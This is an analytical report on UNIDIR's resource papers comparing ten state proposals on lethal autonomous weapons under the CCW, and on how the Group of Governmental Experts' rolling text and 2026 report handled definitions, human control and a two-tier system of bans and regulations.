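# UNIDIR's resource paper comparing state proposals on lethal autonomous weapons

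## What the paper is and how it was made

In July 2022 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous, voluntarily funded institute within the UN, published *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Two UNIDIR researchers, Alisha Anand and Ioana Puscas, wrote it as a "resource paper" for diplomats, comparing what governments had proposed to do about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are roughly weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention, though states do not agree on a definition. The 2022 edition sorted six proposals into ten themes. The 2023 edition, which Anand and Puscas published ten months later under the same title, sorted ten proposals into eleven themes.

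### The treaty and its expert group

States submitted the proposals to a body of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty. Its rules on weapons are in five protocols, each covering a kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers, or the remnants of weapons. The treaty has 128 parties, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). These High Contracting Parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. States can also use procedure to hold up talks. The *CCW Report*, from the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure and blocking observers, which kept past meetings from discussing substantive issues.

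Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces talks on LAWS to a 2013 mandate for informal expert meetings. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them and must also decide by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding Guiding Principles, which cover matters such as legal checks on new weapons and the protection of peaceful AI research. Many later proposals build on these principles.

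The two editions fall under successive mandates. In December 2021 the parties asked the GGE to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures by consensus, with the CCW's existing protocols as one example. In November 2022 they renewed the mandate and asked the group to "intensify" that work. Neither decision authorised the GGE to negotiate a treaty.

A third mandate, from late 2023, was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The GGE's Dutch chair worked on this through a "rolling text", a draft that he revised from session to session, and in September 2026 the GGE adopted a report setting out such elements. The CCW's review conference that November could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on them.

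### From a roundtable to two editions

The GGE met twice in 2022, on 7–11 March and 25–29 July, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Several states brought new proposals to the March meeting. On 30 May, UNIDIR held an informal roundtable sponsored by New Zealand and Switzerland. Anand and Puscas drafted their comparison as the supporting document for the roundtable and published it in July, with a list of questions to help states prepare for the second session.

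The 2022 edition went out of date almost at once, because China, Russia, a group of seven European states and a group of eight states mostly from Latin America all submitted papers that same month. It therefore contains nothing from China or Russia, and any common ground it records does not take their positions into account. The 2023 edition adds all four papers, which were the main reason for redoing the work.

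New Zealand and Switzerland also sponsored one of the proposals that the paper compares. Germany and the Netherlands, which fund the UNIDIR programme behind the paper, sponsored others. Anand and Puscas disclose all the funding. There is no sign that it shaped the analysis, which stays close to the wording of the proposals.

### The ten proposals

Most of the proposals are based on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Several also use a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with IHL and regulate the rest. The table uses Anand and Puscas's short names for the proposals, but reorders the list to put proposals with shared sponsors next to each other.

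| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost Paper | Latin America: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru, Uruguay; Europe: Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Malta, Switzerland; Africa: Nigeria, Sierra Leone; Asia and the Pacific: Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Philippines, Sri Lanka, State of Palestine | April 2022 | A commitment to work towards prohibitions and limits; legal form left open |
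| Elements | Chile, Mexico | Introduced August 2021 | A legally binding instrument |
| Roadmap | Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, Philippines, Sierra Leone, State of Palestine, Uruguay | March 2022 | A mandate to negotiate a binding CCW protocol |
| Protocol VI | Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, Philippines, Sierra Leone, Uruguay | July 2022 | The draft text of such a protocol, in seven articles |
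| Outline | France, Germany | September 2021 | A framework of measures that states carry out nationally |
| Group Working Paper | Finland, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | July 2022 | Consensus on a two-tier approach |
| Principles and Good Practices | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | March 2022 | Non-binding principles and practices, applied nationally |
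| IHL Document | United Kingdom | March 2022 | A non-binding manual on how IHL applies |
| China Working Paper | China | July 2022 | Prohibition of "unacceptable" systems, regulation of "acceptable" ones |
| Russia Working Paper | Russia | July 2022 | Measures to ensure compliance with existing IHL |

The ten documents share sponsors, so they don't represent ten independent positions. Their lists contain 61 sponsorships but only 38 distinct sponsors, who fall into five groups with no member in common. Every sponsor of the Elements, the Roadmap and Protocol VI also signed the Signpost Paper, and seven states signed three of those four. France and Germany wrote the Outline and then joined five other European states in the Group Working Paper. The United Kingdom wrote the IHL Document alone and is one of the six sponsors of the Principles and Good Practices.

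This changes how to read the results. For instance, Anand and Puscas report that three proposals (the Elements, the Roadmap and the Signpost Paper) treat human *control* over the weapon as essential for compliance with IHL, while two (the Roadmap and the Principles and Good Practices) treat context-based human *judgement* as essential. All three proposals in the first set come from the Signpost group, whereas the two in the second come from the Roadmap's sponsors and from the United States and its partners. The position found in fewer proposals therefore arguably has wider agreement.

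### How the comparison works

Anand and Puscas first chose themes from the proposals and from the GGE's debates over the years. The 2023 edition has eleven: the application of IHL; prohibitions and regulations; human rights law and international criminal law; characterization (the GGE's word for a working description of LAWS that falls short of a legal definition); human–machine interaction and human control; responsibility and accountability; legal reviews of weapons; risk mitigation; ethics; peaceful uses of AI; and the potential benefits of autonomy in weapons.

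They then sorted excerpts from each proposal into tables, one per theme, so a delegate can find what everyone wrote about legal reviews in a single table. These tables make up Annex A, which UNIDIR (2023) issued as a separate file. Finally, Anand and Puscas compared the excerpts in each table, looking for common language, similar views, differences and points that needed more discussion. The main text comes from this comparison.

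Anand and Puscas call that last step a content analysis. In social science, the term often implies a coding scheme, counts, and a check that two readers would code a passage the same way. Their paper describes none of these, and the result is closer to careful paraphrase with attributions. That is probably more useful to a negotiator than a table of scores, but it means the paper states no threshold for "common ground", and the two of them judged when the wording was close enough to qualify.

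UNIDIR's resource paper is intended to be descriptive, with no value judgement on any proposal. It cautions that the proposals differ in purpose, scope and length, which made one-to-one comparison hard. Omissions are also hard to interpret. For example, China's paper does not explicitly refer to legal reviews and mentions only a duty to manage the legal risks of AI. That could be because China objects to reviews or just because its paper is short, and the comparison method provides no way to determine which.

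One passage may also appear under several themes. For example, the Roadmap refers to the Martens clause, an old formula that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Anand and Puscas discuss this reference under both IHL and ethics. This is reasonable, since the clause concerns both, but anyone who adds up agreements across themes will count some passages twice.

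States understand "emerging technologies" in this field differently, so Anand and Puscas use the GGE's phrase throughout, "weapons systems based on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS". The phrase is neutral, but it can hide the fact that two governments that seem to accept the same rule have different weapons in mind.

### What changed between the editions

The second edition added the four papers of July 2022 and replaced the text referred to as "the Elements", so a quotation from "the Elements" needs to identify the edition. In the 2022 edition, the name refers to a June 2021 text by Brazil, Chile and Mexico, which recommended a normative framework "conducive to" a legally binding instrument. In the 2023 edition, it refers to a later text by Chile and Mexico alone, which recommends the binding instrument itself. Anand and Puscas reported that, under the older text, states and individuals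 stay responsible for violations during a weapon's development as well as its use. Their account of the newer text doesn't include this point.

Adding proposals also reduced unanimity. All the proposals covered legal reviews in 2022, but only "the majority" did in 2023. The added theme on benefits rests on only two papers, one from Russia and one from China. Russia wrote that autonomous weapons do not act out of revenge or panic and could reduce strikes on civilians. China wrote that autonomy helps forces survive on the battlefield and that military AI should reduce casualties. The theme did not exist when these two states were absent, so the choice of documents shaped the list of themes as well as the findings under each.

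The revision was uneven. The 2022 edition dates the Outline to September 2022, two months after that edition came out, and the 2023 edition corrects this to September 2021. But the 2023 section on responsibility still opens by referring to "the five proposals" that express a view, though it goes on to describe what Russia, China and others wrote on the same subject. It also still calls the Signpost Paper by its old name, the "Working Paper". Counts in the 2023 edition are worth checking against the surrounding text.

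The largest cut was the closing list of open questions. Anand and Puscas had written it for the session of July 2022, which may be why they dropped it, though they give no reason. The session did not answer the questions. In brief, they were:

1. **IHL:** How can forces using these weapons respect distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (no excessive civilian harm) and precaution? What does the Martens clause require in practice, and what part do humans play in compliance?
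2. **Prohibitions and regulations:** Which criteria put a weapon under a complete ban, how far should bans reach, and what other limits should apply?
3. **Human rights and criminal law:** Which parts of them are relevant?
4. **Characterization:** What would a description centred on the human element involve, and how wide should it be?
5. **Human control:** What does IHL compliance demand of it as machine learning advances, and what follows if autonomy is a matter of degree?
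6. **Responsibility:** How do state and individual responsibility apply, and which measures would secure them?
7. **Legal reviews:** How can states review systems that vary in autonomy or use machine learning?
8. **Risk:** How can standards fit particular systems and settings?
9. **Ethics:** How would humanity and public conscience decide whether and how such weapons may be used?
10. **Peaceful uses:** How can states protect civilian AI while they debate bans?

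### Who and what is missing

UNIDIR says the 2023 edition covers proposals submitted up to the end of 2022, but Anand and Puscas leave out two submissions that UNODA lists from that year. One is a written commentary by twelve states calling for a binding instrument, which would have added little, since all twelve also signed the Signpost Paper. The more important omission is a working paper that Venezuela submitted on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred states, and other parties to the CCW.

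The cut-off also left the second edition out of date. It appeared in May 2023, the month of that year's second GGE session, but its comparison includes none of the six working papers that UNODA lists for the 2023 sessions. Austria, the State of Palestine, Pakistan and Russia each submitted one. The United States and its partners, now joined by Poland, moved from principles to draft articles. Fourteen states sponsored a revised draft protocol, up from eight for the 2022 version.

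The 38 sponsors make up at most 30 per cent of the CCW's present membership, and some of the states outside that group are active in the discussions. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted who spoke at the GGE in March 2026. At least nine of the 26 most active states had sponsored none of the ten proposals: Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, India, Israel, Italy, Pakistan, Singapore and Türkiye. Brazil is a slightly odd case, since it chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023 and had co-sponsored the older Elements text.

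UNIDIR's method is good at showing where the wording of two proposals agrees or differs, but it cannot show how many governments hold a view. Only three of the ten proposals have a binding instrument as their stated goal, yet by 2026 Automated Decision Research had recorded 130 states in general support of one.

### From comparison to rolling text

There is little evidence that anyone used the paper. UNODA includes the 2023 edition in a list of resources on autonomous weapons, which shows that the office thought it worth reading but not that any delegation drafted from it.

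The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took over the work of merging the proposals. He described it in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. He had offered the first rolling text at the second session of 2024, as a synthesis of states' proposals and positions and of the GGE's earlier work. He did not mention UNIDIR's comparison. In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the campaign group Article 36 found that the draft gathered points on which many states had agreed for some time, the same kind of convergence that Anand and Puscas had looked for. Further versions of the rolling text followed, the last in June 2026.

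The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026, or in the early hours of 5 September according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Either date is defensible, because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" on the evening of the 4th while delegates finished. The agreed elements contain a characterization of LAWS; a statement that IHL applies, with related prohibitions and regulations; a requirement of control and human judgement; measures against risk; and provisions on responsibility. Most of UNIDIR's themes are recognisable in that list.

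Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes that removed the reference to ethics and narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. The changes also removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought some of these changes "at last minute".

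The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. It left the elements' legal status open. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, Türkiye's delegate said in the hours before adoption that his country accepted the elements on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations. The delegate added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

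## What counts as an autonomous weapon and what human control means

Nearly every proposal describes an autonomous weapon by what a human does not do, so the disputes over definition and human control are hard to separate. The GGE had no agreed description of LAWS in 2022, but paragraph 25 of its September 2026 report now gives one, which uses wording from more than one side.

### The rival characterizations

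The Roadmap, the Elements and the Signpost Paper offer the broadest test. In Anand and Puscas's paraphrase, a weapon system may count as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them "without direct human intervention". Protocol VI has almost the same test and calls selecting, targeting and engaging the weapon's "critical functions". Selecting means choosing which object to attack, and engaging means attacking it. The test does not depend on a particular technology.

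The Principles and Good Practices, put forward by six states, adds a condition. It says it is most relevant to systems that select and engage targets with lethal force where the operator "does not identify specific targets" before activation. If a commander picks out one ship and launches a missile that finds its own way there, the missile falls outside that description. It is debatable how much this condition narrows the field, because the Roadmap's test might exclude the missile too. If a human has already chosen the target, the machine arguably hasn't selected anything. The word "direct" does make the Roadmap's test slightly broader, since someone who chooses only a type of target has intervened, but not directly.

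In the Outline, France and Germany described only the weapons they wanted to prohibit, "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", which operate completely outside a human chain of command and control. They accepted that a machine may do some of the calculation involved in identifying a target, up to the point of engagement. The Group Working Paper's seven sponsors used the same term for systems completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They also proposed rules for a larger class, "lethal weapons systems featuring autonomy", but Anand and Puscas report no definition of it. The European wording is therefore narrower than the Roadmap's, which describes autonomous weapons in general rather than only the worst case.

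Russia's definition is the narrowest. It covers a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" intended for combat and support missions without any operator involvement. Russia expressly excluded unmanned aerial vehicles and existing highly automated military systems. Read literally, the definition fits a driverless supply truck better than an attack drone, because it includes support missions and never mentions targets. Russia also wrote that any definition should allow for the future development of LAWS, yet its own exempts drones however autonomous they become.

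China distinguished "unacceptable" from "acceptable" systems. One characteristic of an unacceptable system is that no human intervenes at any point while it carries out a task, from observation to action. Autonomy at only some of those stages may be permissible. China also asked the GGE to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons aimed at equipment and those aimed at people.

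These formulas reflect a disagreement about tactics. China argued that the definition is the key to negotiating any practical controls, because the technology also has civilian uses and a broader discussion makes it harder to reach a result. At the GGE's September 2025 session, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025) instead urged a broad characterization, with prohibitions and obligations worked out within it. The campaign has the better argument, at least under a two-tier approach, because a weapon outside a narrow definition escapes even the mildest rule, while a broad definition doesn't commit anyone to banning everything it covers. The sponsors of the Principles and Good Practices made a compatible point when they wrote that a characterization should not prejudge policy choices.

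Anand and Puscas found some common ground here, but only between two proposals, the Roadmap and the Principles and Good Practices. Both treat autonomy as a spectrum and state that technical features alone may not be enough to characterize these weapons. Both also state that the description should focus on the human element and its interface with the machine.

### Lethality

States also disagreed about whether a weapon has to be lethal to count as an autonomous weapon. The Roadmap's sponsors wanted the GGE to affirm that lethality is an effect of a weapon or a way of using it, not an intrinsic characteristic. They argued that any weapon system can violate international law, whether or not it kills. For instance, the rule against attacking civilian objects protects a water plant even when nobody is inside.

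China argued that the GGE should focus on autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload. It wrote that the CCW is not meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that a discussion that departs from lethality would go against the treaty's goal and make it difficult to judge the effects of AI objectively.

The CCW's record gives this argument only modest support. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers deals with an injury rather than death, and China's paper cites that protocol as the model for a ban on unacceptable systems. The GGE's mandate supports China's argument better because it contains the word "lethal".

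The Outline, the Group Working Paper, the Principles and Good Practices, and Russia's paper also include lethal force in their descriptions. The sponsors of these four papers and China's include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. But Anand and Puscas report an argument for the requirement only from China. The other papers may simply have taken the word "lethal" from the GGE's title. Russia's paper uses the word in the term it defines but not in the definition.

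The GGE's later drafts moved towards the Roadmap. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version dated 18 December 2025, keeps a system within the characterization even if forces can use it merely to damage objects or injure people, without killing anyone. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that the chair deleted a definition of "lethal" in the same revision. The compromise keeps "lethal" in the name without making death a requirement, but the text does not settle whether a weapon that could never kill anyone would count.

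### The characterization in the GGE's drafts and report

The December 2025 text describes a LAWS as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", and it must do so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks".

This is the Roadmap's kind of test with one function added. The functions are joined by "and", so a system has to perform all three to qualify, and one that leaves identification to a human could fall outside the definition. Acheson reports that the chair had put "identify" back in and written a new subparagraph to keep it from narrowing the scope. Under that subparagraph, a system still counts as a LAWS if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. A few observers told the chair in January 2026 that this was not enough.

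The wording took a lot of work. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two revisions of the characterization, dated 3 and 4 September 2025. A year later, the chair proposed starting the final session with paragraph 25, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair read out the understandings behind the paragraph hours before the GGE adopted its report. The test is what a system "is capable of" doing, not the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The chair added that the GGE had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. He did not say who had made them, but Russia's 2022 definition was of this type, since it referred to what a system is intended for.

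The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which does not appear in the December text. It means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they set only a category of targets and the system works out which objects in that category to attack, the system is still a LAWS. The explanation implies that a system sent against a formation already picked out by a human is not a LAWS. This is close to the condition in the Principles and Good Practices, but extends it to groups.

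The functional test came from the Roadmap's side, and the exception resembles one that the United States and its partners had proposed. Neither the December text nor the chair's explanation includes Russia's exemption for drones, though the December text allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. The GGE also did not limit the whole subject to weapons outside any chain of command.

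Paragraph 25 remains a working description, so any party can reopen the definition. Türkiye's delegate said that it was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. The November 2026 review conference did not give it legal force. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed there to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status.

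### What the proposals require of human control

The proposals use at least five terms for the human involvement they want to keep. The Signpost Paper, the IHL Document and China's paper use "human control". France, Germany and their five European partners preferred "appropriate" or "sufficient" human control. The Roadmap and Protocol VI use "meaningful human control", and the Elements uses both that phrase and "sufficient control". The Principles and Good Practices uses "control" and "human command and control".

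The practical requirements are more informative than the adjectives alone. The table lists the main ones in the order they arise, from preparation to use.

| Requirement | More demanding wording | Less demanding or more flexible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Elements: the operator is certain that the system identifies, selects and engages targets reliably and predictably | Group Working Paper: people understand the system well enough to predict and explain its behaviour |
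| Training | Principles and Good Practices: operators and commanders learn the system's capabilities and limitations in realistic environments | China Working Paper: "comprehensive and systematic training" of personnel |
| Limits on use | Signpost Paper: limits on target type, duration, area and scale | Outline and Group Working Paper: limits of time and place that vary with the situation |
| Supervision | Elements: constant human supervision, and no change to the mission's parameters without human validation | Outline and Group Working Paper: human approval for substantial changes to those parameters |
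| Switching off | China Working Paper: humans can suspend an acceptable system at any time | Outline and Group Working Paper: humans can deactivate the system when necessary, "unless technically not feasible" |

Several proposals fall between these positions. The Signpost Paper calls for oversight that allows timely intervention and deactivation, and Protocol VI calls for "remote or controlled deactivation". The Principles and Good Practices lists the same limits on targets, time, place and scale as the Signpost Paper, but as measures that states might take to reduce risk. Russia calls for legal training but does not link it to control.

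The Roadmap defines control more by its purpose than by a procedure. Its sponsors described meaningful human control as context-based, dynamic and dependent on the situation. Such control must let humans make moral and legal judgements about whether the effects of an attack are acceptable, and a user must be responsible for those effects. This definition explains well why control matters, but an engineer could not use it as a design specification.

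The phrase "unless technically not feasible" lifts the deactivation requirement where it would matter most, such as when a weapon has lost its radio link through jamming or distance and nobody can call it back. France, Germany and their partners would accept such a weapon if no technical means of deactivating it existed, provided it met their other conditions. It is unclear whether the exception covers only deactivation or also human approval for changes to the mission, because Anand and Puscas's paraphrase puts it at the end of a sentence about both.

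### The United Kingdom's questions

In its IHL Document, the United Kingdom asked how anyone would apply requirements like these. It asked what level of understanding is acceptable, how to measure it, and how much each person in the chain of authority needs. It also asked how to train forces to use AI-enabled systems under great stress, and how that training would change with the level of autonomy.

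Other questions concerned the weapon in operation, including how commanders should set limits and how they might abort an attack. There were also questions about what kind of testing is necessary, what failure rate is acceptable, and what happens to the test results if a system continues to learn "in the wild". Another was how an understanding of the situation passes between human and system.

These are the right questions, though they could be read as a way of postponing commitments, since a list of questions binds nobody and the United Kingdom wanted a non-binding manual. Anand and Puscas report no acceptable failure rate from any of the ten proposals. The Elements would require the operator to be "certain" of the system's reliability, a standard no weapon can meet if "certain" means that it never fails. The Group Working Paper uses "sufficient assurance", which is achievable, but someone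 must still decide what is sufficient. A state could agree to either standard without knowing which of its weapons would meet it.

### Whether the shared vocabulary hides disagreement

Anand and Puscas found general common ground among the proposals on human control, most of it inherited from the Guiding Principles. The proposals generally hold that human involvement should ensure that a weapon's use complies with international law, that humans cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine, and that the weapon must operate within a responsible chain of human control. They differ on the quality and extent of that involvement.

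Both findings are accurate, but the papers agree less than they appear to. They disagree mainly about when humans must exercise control. A commander might study an area, set limits of time and place, and then launch a weapon that nobody can contact. The European papers suggest that this weapon is under human control, because the commander exercised judgement beforehand and the exception covers the missing communications link. The Elements suggests that it is not, because the proposal requires constant supervision and the ability to interrupt. All of these papers use the word "control", so Anand and Puscas could fairly list them as similar.

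The general agreement on human control commits states to little, as Russia's position in 2026 shows. According to the United Nations record of the preparatory meeting for the review conference, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control, and wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches", which Russia's position would allow.

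### Human control in the GGE's drafts and report

The rolling text replaced the competing phrases with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", dropping the word "meaningful". The new phrase combines the "judgement" that the United States and its partners had emphasised with the Signpost group's "control", and it lets the amount of judgement and control vary with the circumstances.

The rule on human judgement and control became weaker. The November 2024 version included a prohibition on employing LAWS that operate without such control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. The December 2025 text has no such prohibition, but states that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS are lawful, and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. At the January consultation, one delegation still wanted a ban on systems that do not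 allow for human judgement and control.

Most of the measures on the December list resemble measures from 2022. A human has to assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out autonomously. Without human intervention, the system should not be able to "significantly" change the mission's parameters, including through real-time machine learning. Some observers objected to the word "significantly" because it permits smaller changes.

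The GGE on LAWS avoided the need for the European exception on deactivation. It says states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. A weapon beyond radio contact could therefore comply by disabling itself. This is better than an exemption, although a timer would disable the weapon without a human decision.

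The chair also moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. This placement suggests that human control goes beyond what current law requires. Türkiye rejected this reading just before the GGE adopted the report. Its delegate said that the references to control set no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised.

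According to the chair's summary, the adopted report keeps the requirement and specifies how people are to meet it, but the order of the words seems to have changed. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) referred to "human judgement and control" in the draft. In September, both the chair and Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The September wording comes from automatic transcripts of speech, so it is weak evidence of a change. If the new order is deliberate, it favours states that accept a human decision beforehand as enough.

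In January, some participants complained that the December text lacked earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July, paragraph 39(c) of the draft report included a requirement of this kind, and the ICRC urged states to keep it, arguing that adequately predictable and reliable functions are essential to meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch reported that the requirement was among the late deletions in September. The chair's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. This keeps the "understanding" that many of the 2022 proposals asked for, but omits the properties that would make a system understandable.

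The United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The December text has no rule in exactly those words, but its closest provision is on human assessment of legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

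*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), Xinhua's summary of the Post's report, adds that the two states each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, where smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. It also says that a 2023 US Defense Department directive contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones, including human-judgement checks on autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June 2026, but the government had not published it by late September.

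## What the proposals would prohibit and what they would regulate

In the 2023 edition, Anand and Puscas found that the two-tier approach, which bans weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulates the rest, was "gaining widespread support", although states disagreed about the form of the rules. They consider six proposals consistent with this approach: the Elements, the Roadmap, Protocol VI, the Signpost Paper, the Group Working Paper and China's paper. The Outline has much the same structure. Of the 38 sponsors Anand and Puscas list, 31 sponsored these seven papers. The other seven sponsors are Russia and the six states behind the Principles and Good Practices, and any one of them can block a decision in the CCW.

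Reaching Critical Will saw the same convergence on a two-tier approach at the GGE's July 2022 session, but noted that states still differed over which weapons to ban and which to regulate. This difference matters more than the convergence, because a state can support two tiers while proposing to ban almost nothing. In a 2024 submission, Russia opposed dividing these weapons into good and bad ones at all.

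### Grounds for a ban

Some of the proposed grounds for prohibition are much older than autonomous weapons. IHL already prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and inherently indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can direct at a specific military target. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), from Australia and five other states, repeats both rules, as do the Roadmap and Protocol VI. The rule on suffering has little to do with autonomy, since a warhead that makes wounds needlessly worse is unlawful whether a person or a computer picks the target.

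Unpredictability is a more specific ground for a ban. Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This ban could be quite broad, since engineers often cannot explain why a neural network classified an object as it did, but Chile and Mexico did not define "sufficiently". The Signpost Paper by Argentina and 22 other states (2022) would ban weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements. The Roadmap has almost the same sentence, but with "prohibit or regulate" instead of "prohibit", which commits its sponsors to less.

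The last common ground for prohibition is a lack of human control. The Signpost Paper and the Roadmap treat weapons that select and engage targets "without any human control" as unlawful. The Group Working Paper, from Finland and six other states (2022), would outlaw those operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Because of the words "any" and "completely", these bans would cover very few weapons. For example, a weapon that a crew launches on a commander's orders is inside a chain of command, whatever it does afterwards.

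By 2022, states had dropped a more ambitious prohibition, a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) describes a group of ten states that wanted a CCW protocol to include this ban alongside others. Seven of the ten sponsored the Roadmap three months later, but Anand and Puscas report no such ban in any of the proposals. The ban would have been easier to apply than a test of human control, because inspectors can usually tell from a weapon's design whether it targets people.

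Article 3 of Argentina and ten other states' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) bans a weapon if its autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" its use does not comply with IHL principles or the dictates of public conscience. Argentina and nine other states' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also joins two similar conditions with "and". Read literally, this wording would not ban an indiscriminate weapon that stays under human control, though existing law forbids it. Anand and Puscas treat the conditions as separate bans. The sponsors probably meant this, since the Roadmap elsewhere treats each condition as enough to make a weapon unlawful, but a treaty would need to fix the wording.

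The UN's version of Protocol VI also has eleven sponsors, while Anand and Puscas list eight. The other three are El Salvador, Guatemala and Kazakhstan. El Salvador is the only sponsor of Protocol VI that had not signed the Signpost Paper.

### The acts covered

According to Anand and Puscas, Russia refers to prohibitions only on use. The Elements and the Principles and Good Practices cover development and use, and the Signpost Paper adds deployment. The Outline and the Group Working Paper cover development, production, acquisition, deployment and use. The Roadmap and Protocol VI cover the most acts, adding possession and transfer to that list. China called for a prohibition without listing any acts.

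A ban on use alone would let a state build, stockpile and export a prohibited weapon as long as its own forces never fired it. A ban on possession would require the state to give up its stocks, and a ban on transfer would stop it from selling them.

### China's five characteristics

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon:

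1. **Lethality:** it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

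China suggested a legal instrument to prohibit weapons that meet "all of the five" conditions. Each condition narrows the ban, so a manufacturer could exempt a weapon that met all five by adding an off switch or freezing its software before launch. IHL already prohibits weapons that meet the fourth condition, killing regardless of target, so the ban wouldn't make any other weapon unlawful to use. It is also hard to see why an army would want such a weapon. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which China uses as its model, sets only one condition, that the weapon be designed to cause permanent blindness.

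China described the characteristics as "not limited to" these five and asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. It is unclear whether any further characteristics would be alternatives or extra conditions, and extra conditions would narrow the ban further.

China's two categories also leave a gap. An "acceptable" weapon must always be under human control, comply with international humanitarian law and allow humans to suspend it at any time. A weapon that nobody can stop but that attacks only military targets fits neither category, and China proposed no rule for it.

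### Rules for the weapons that remain legal

The most common conditions limit the type of target and the duration, area and scale of the attack. These limits keep the commander's information relevant. If a commander checks a small patch of open sea and launches a weapon that shuts down after ten minutes, what the commander saw is probably still true when the weapon strikes. If the weapon instead circles a town for twelve hours, the original check is of little use. Being able to deactivate a weapon helps with unforeseen changes, such as enemy soldiers surrendering.

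The Signpost Paper proposed that states agree on limits on targets, duration and area, whereas the Principles and Good Practices only suggests them. The Roadmap calls for a treaty but lists these limits only among measures that risk mitigation "may include". Protocol VI, a draft treaty, is vaguer on this point than some of the non-binding papers. It has none of these limits, relies on a general duty to keep meaningful human control, and lets the parties add a technical annex later.

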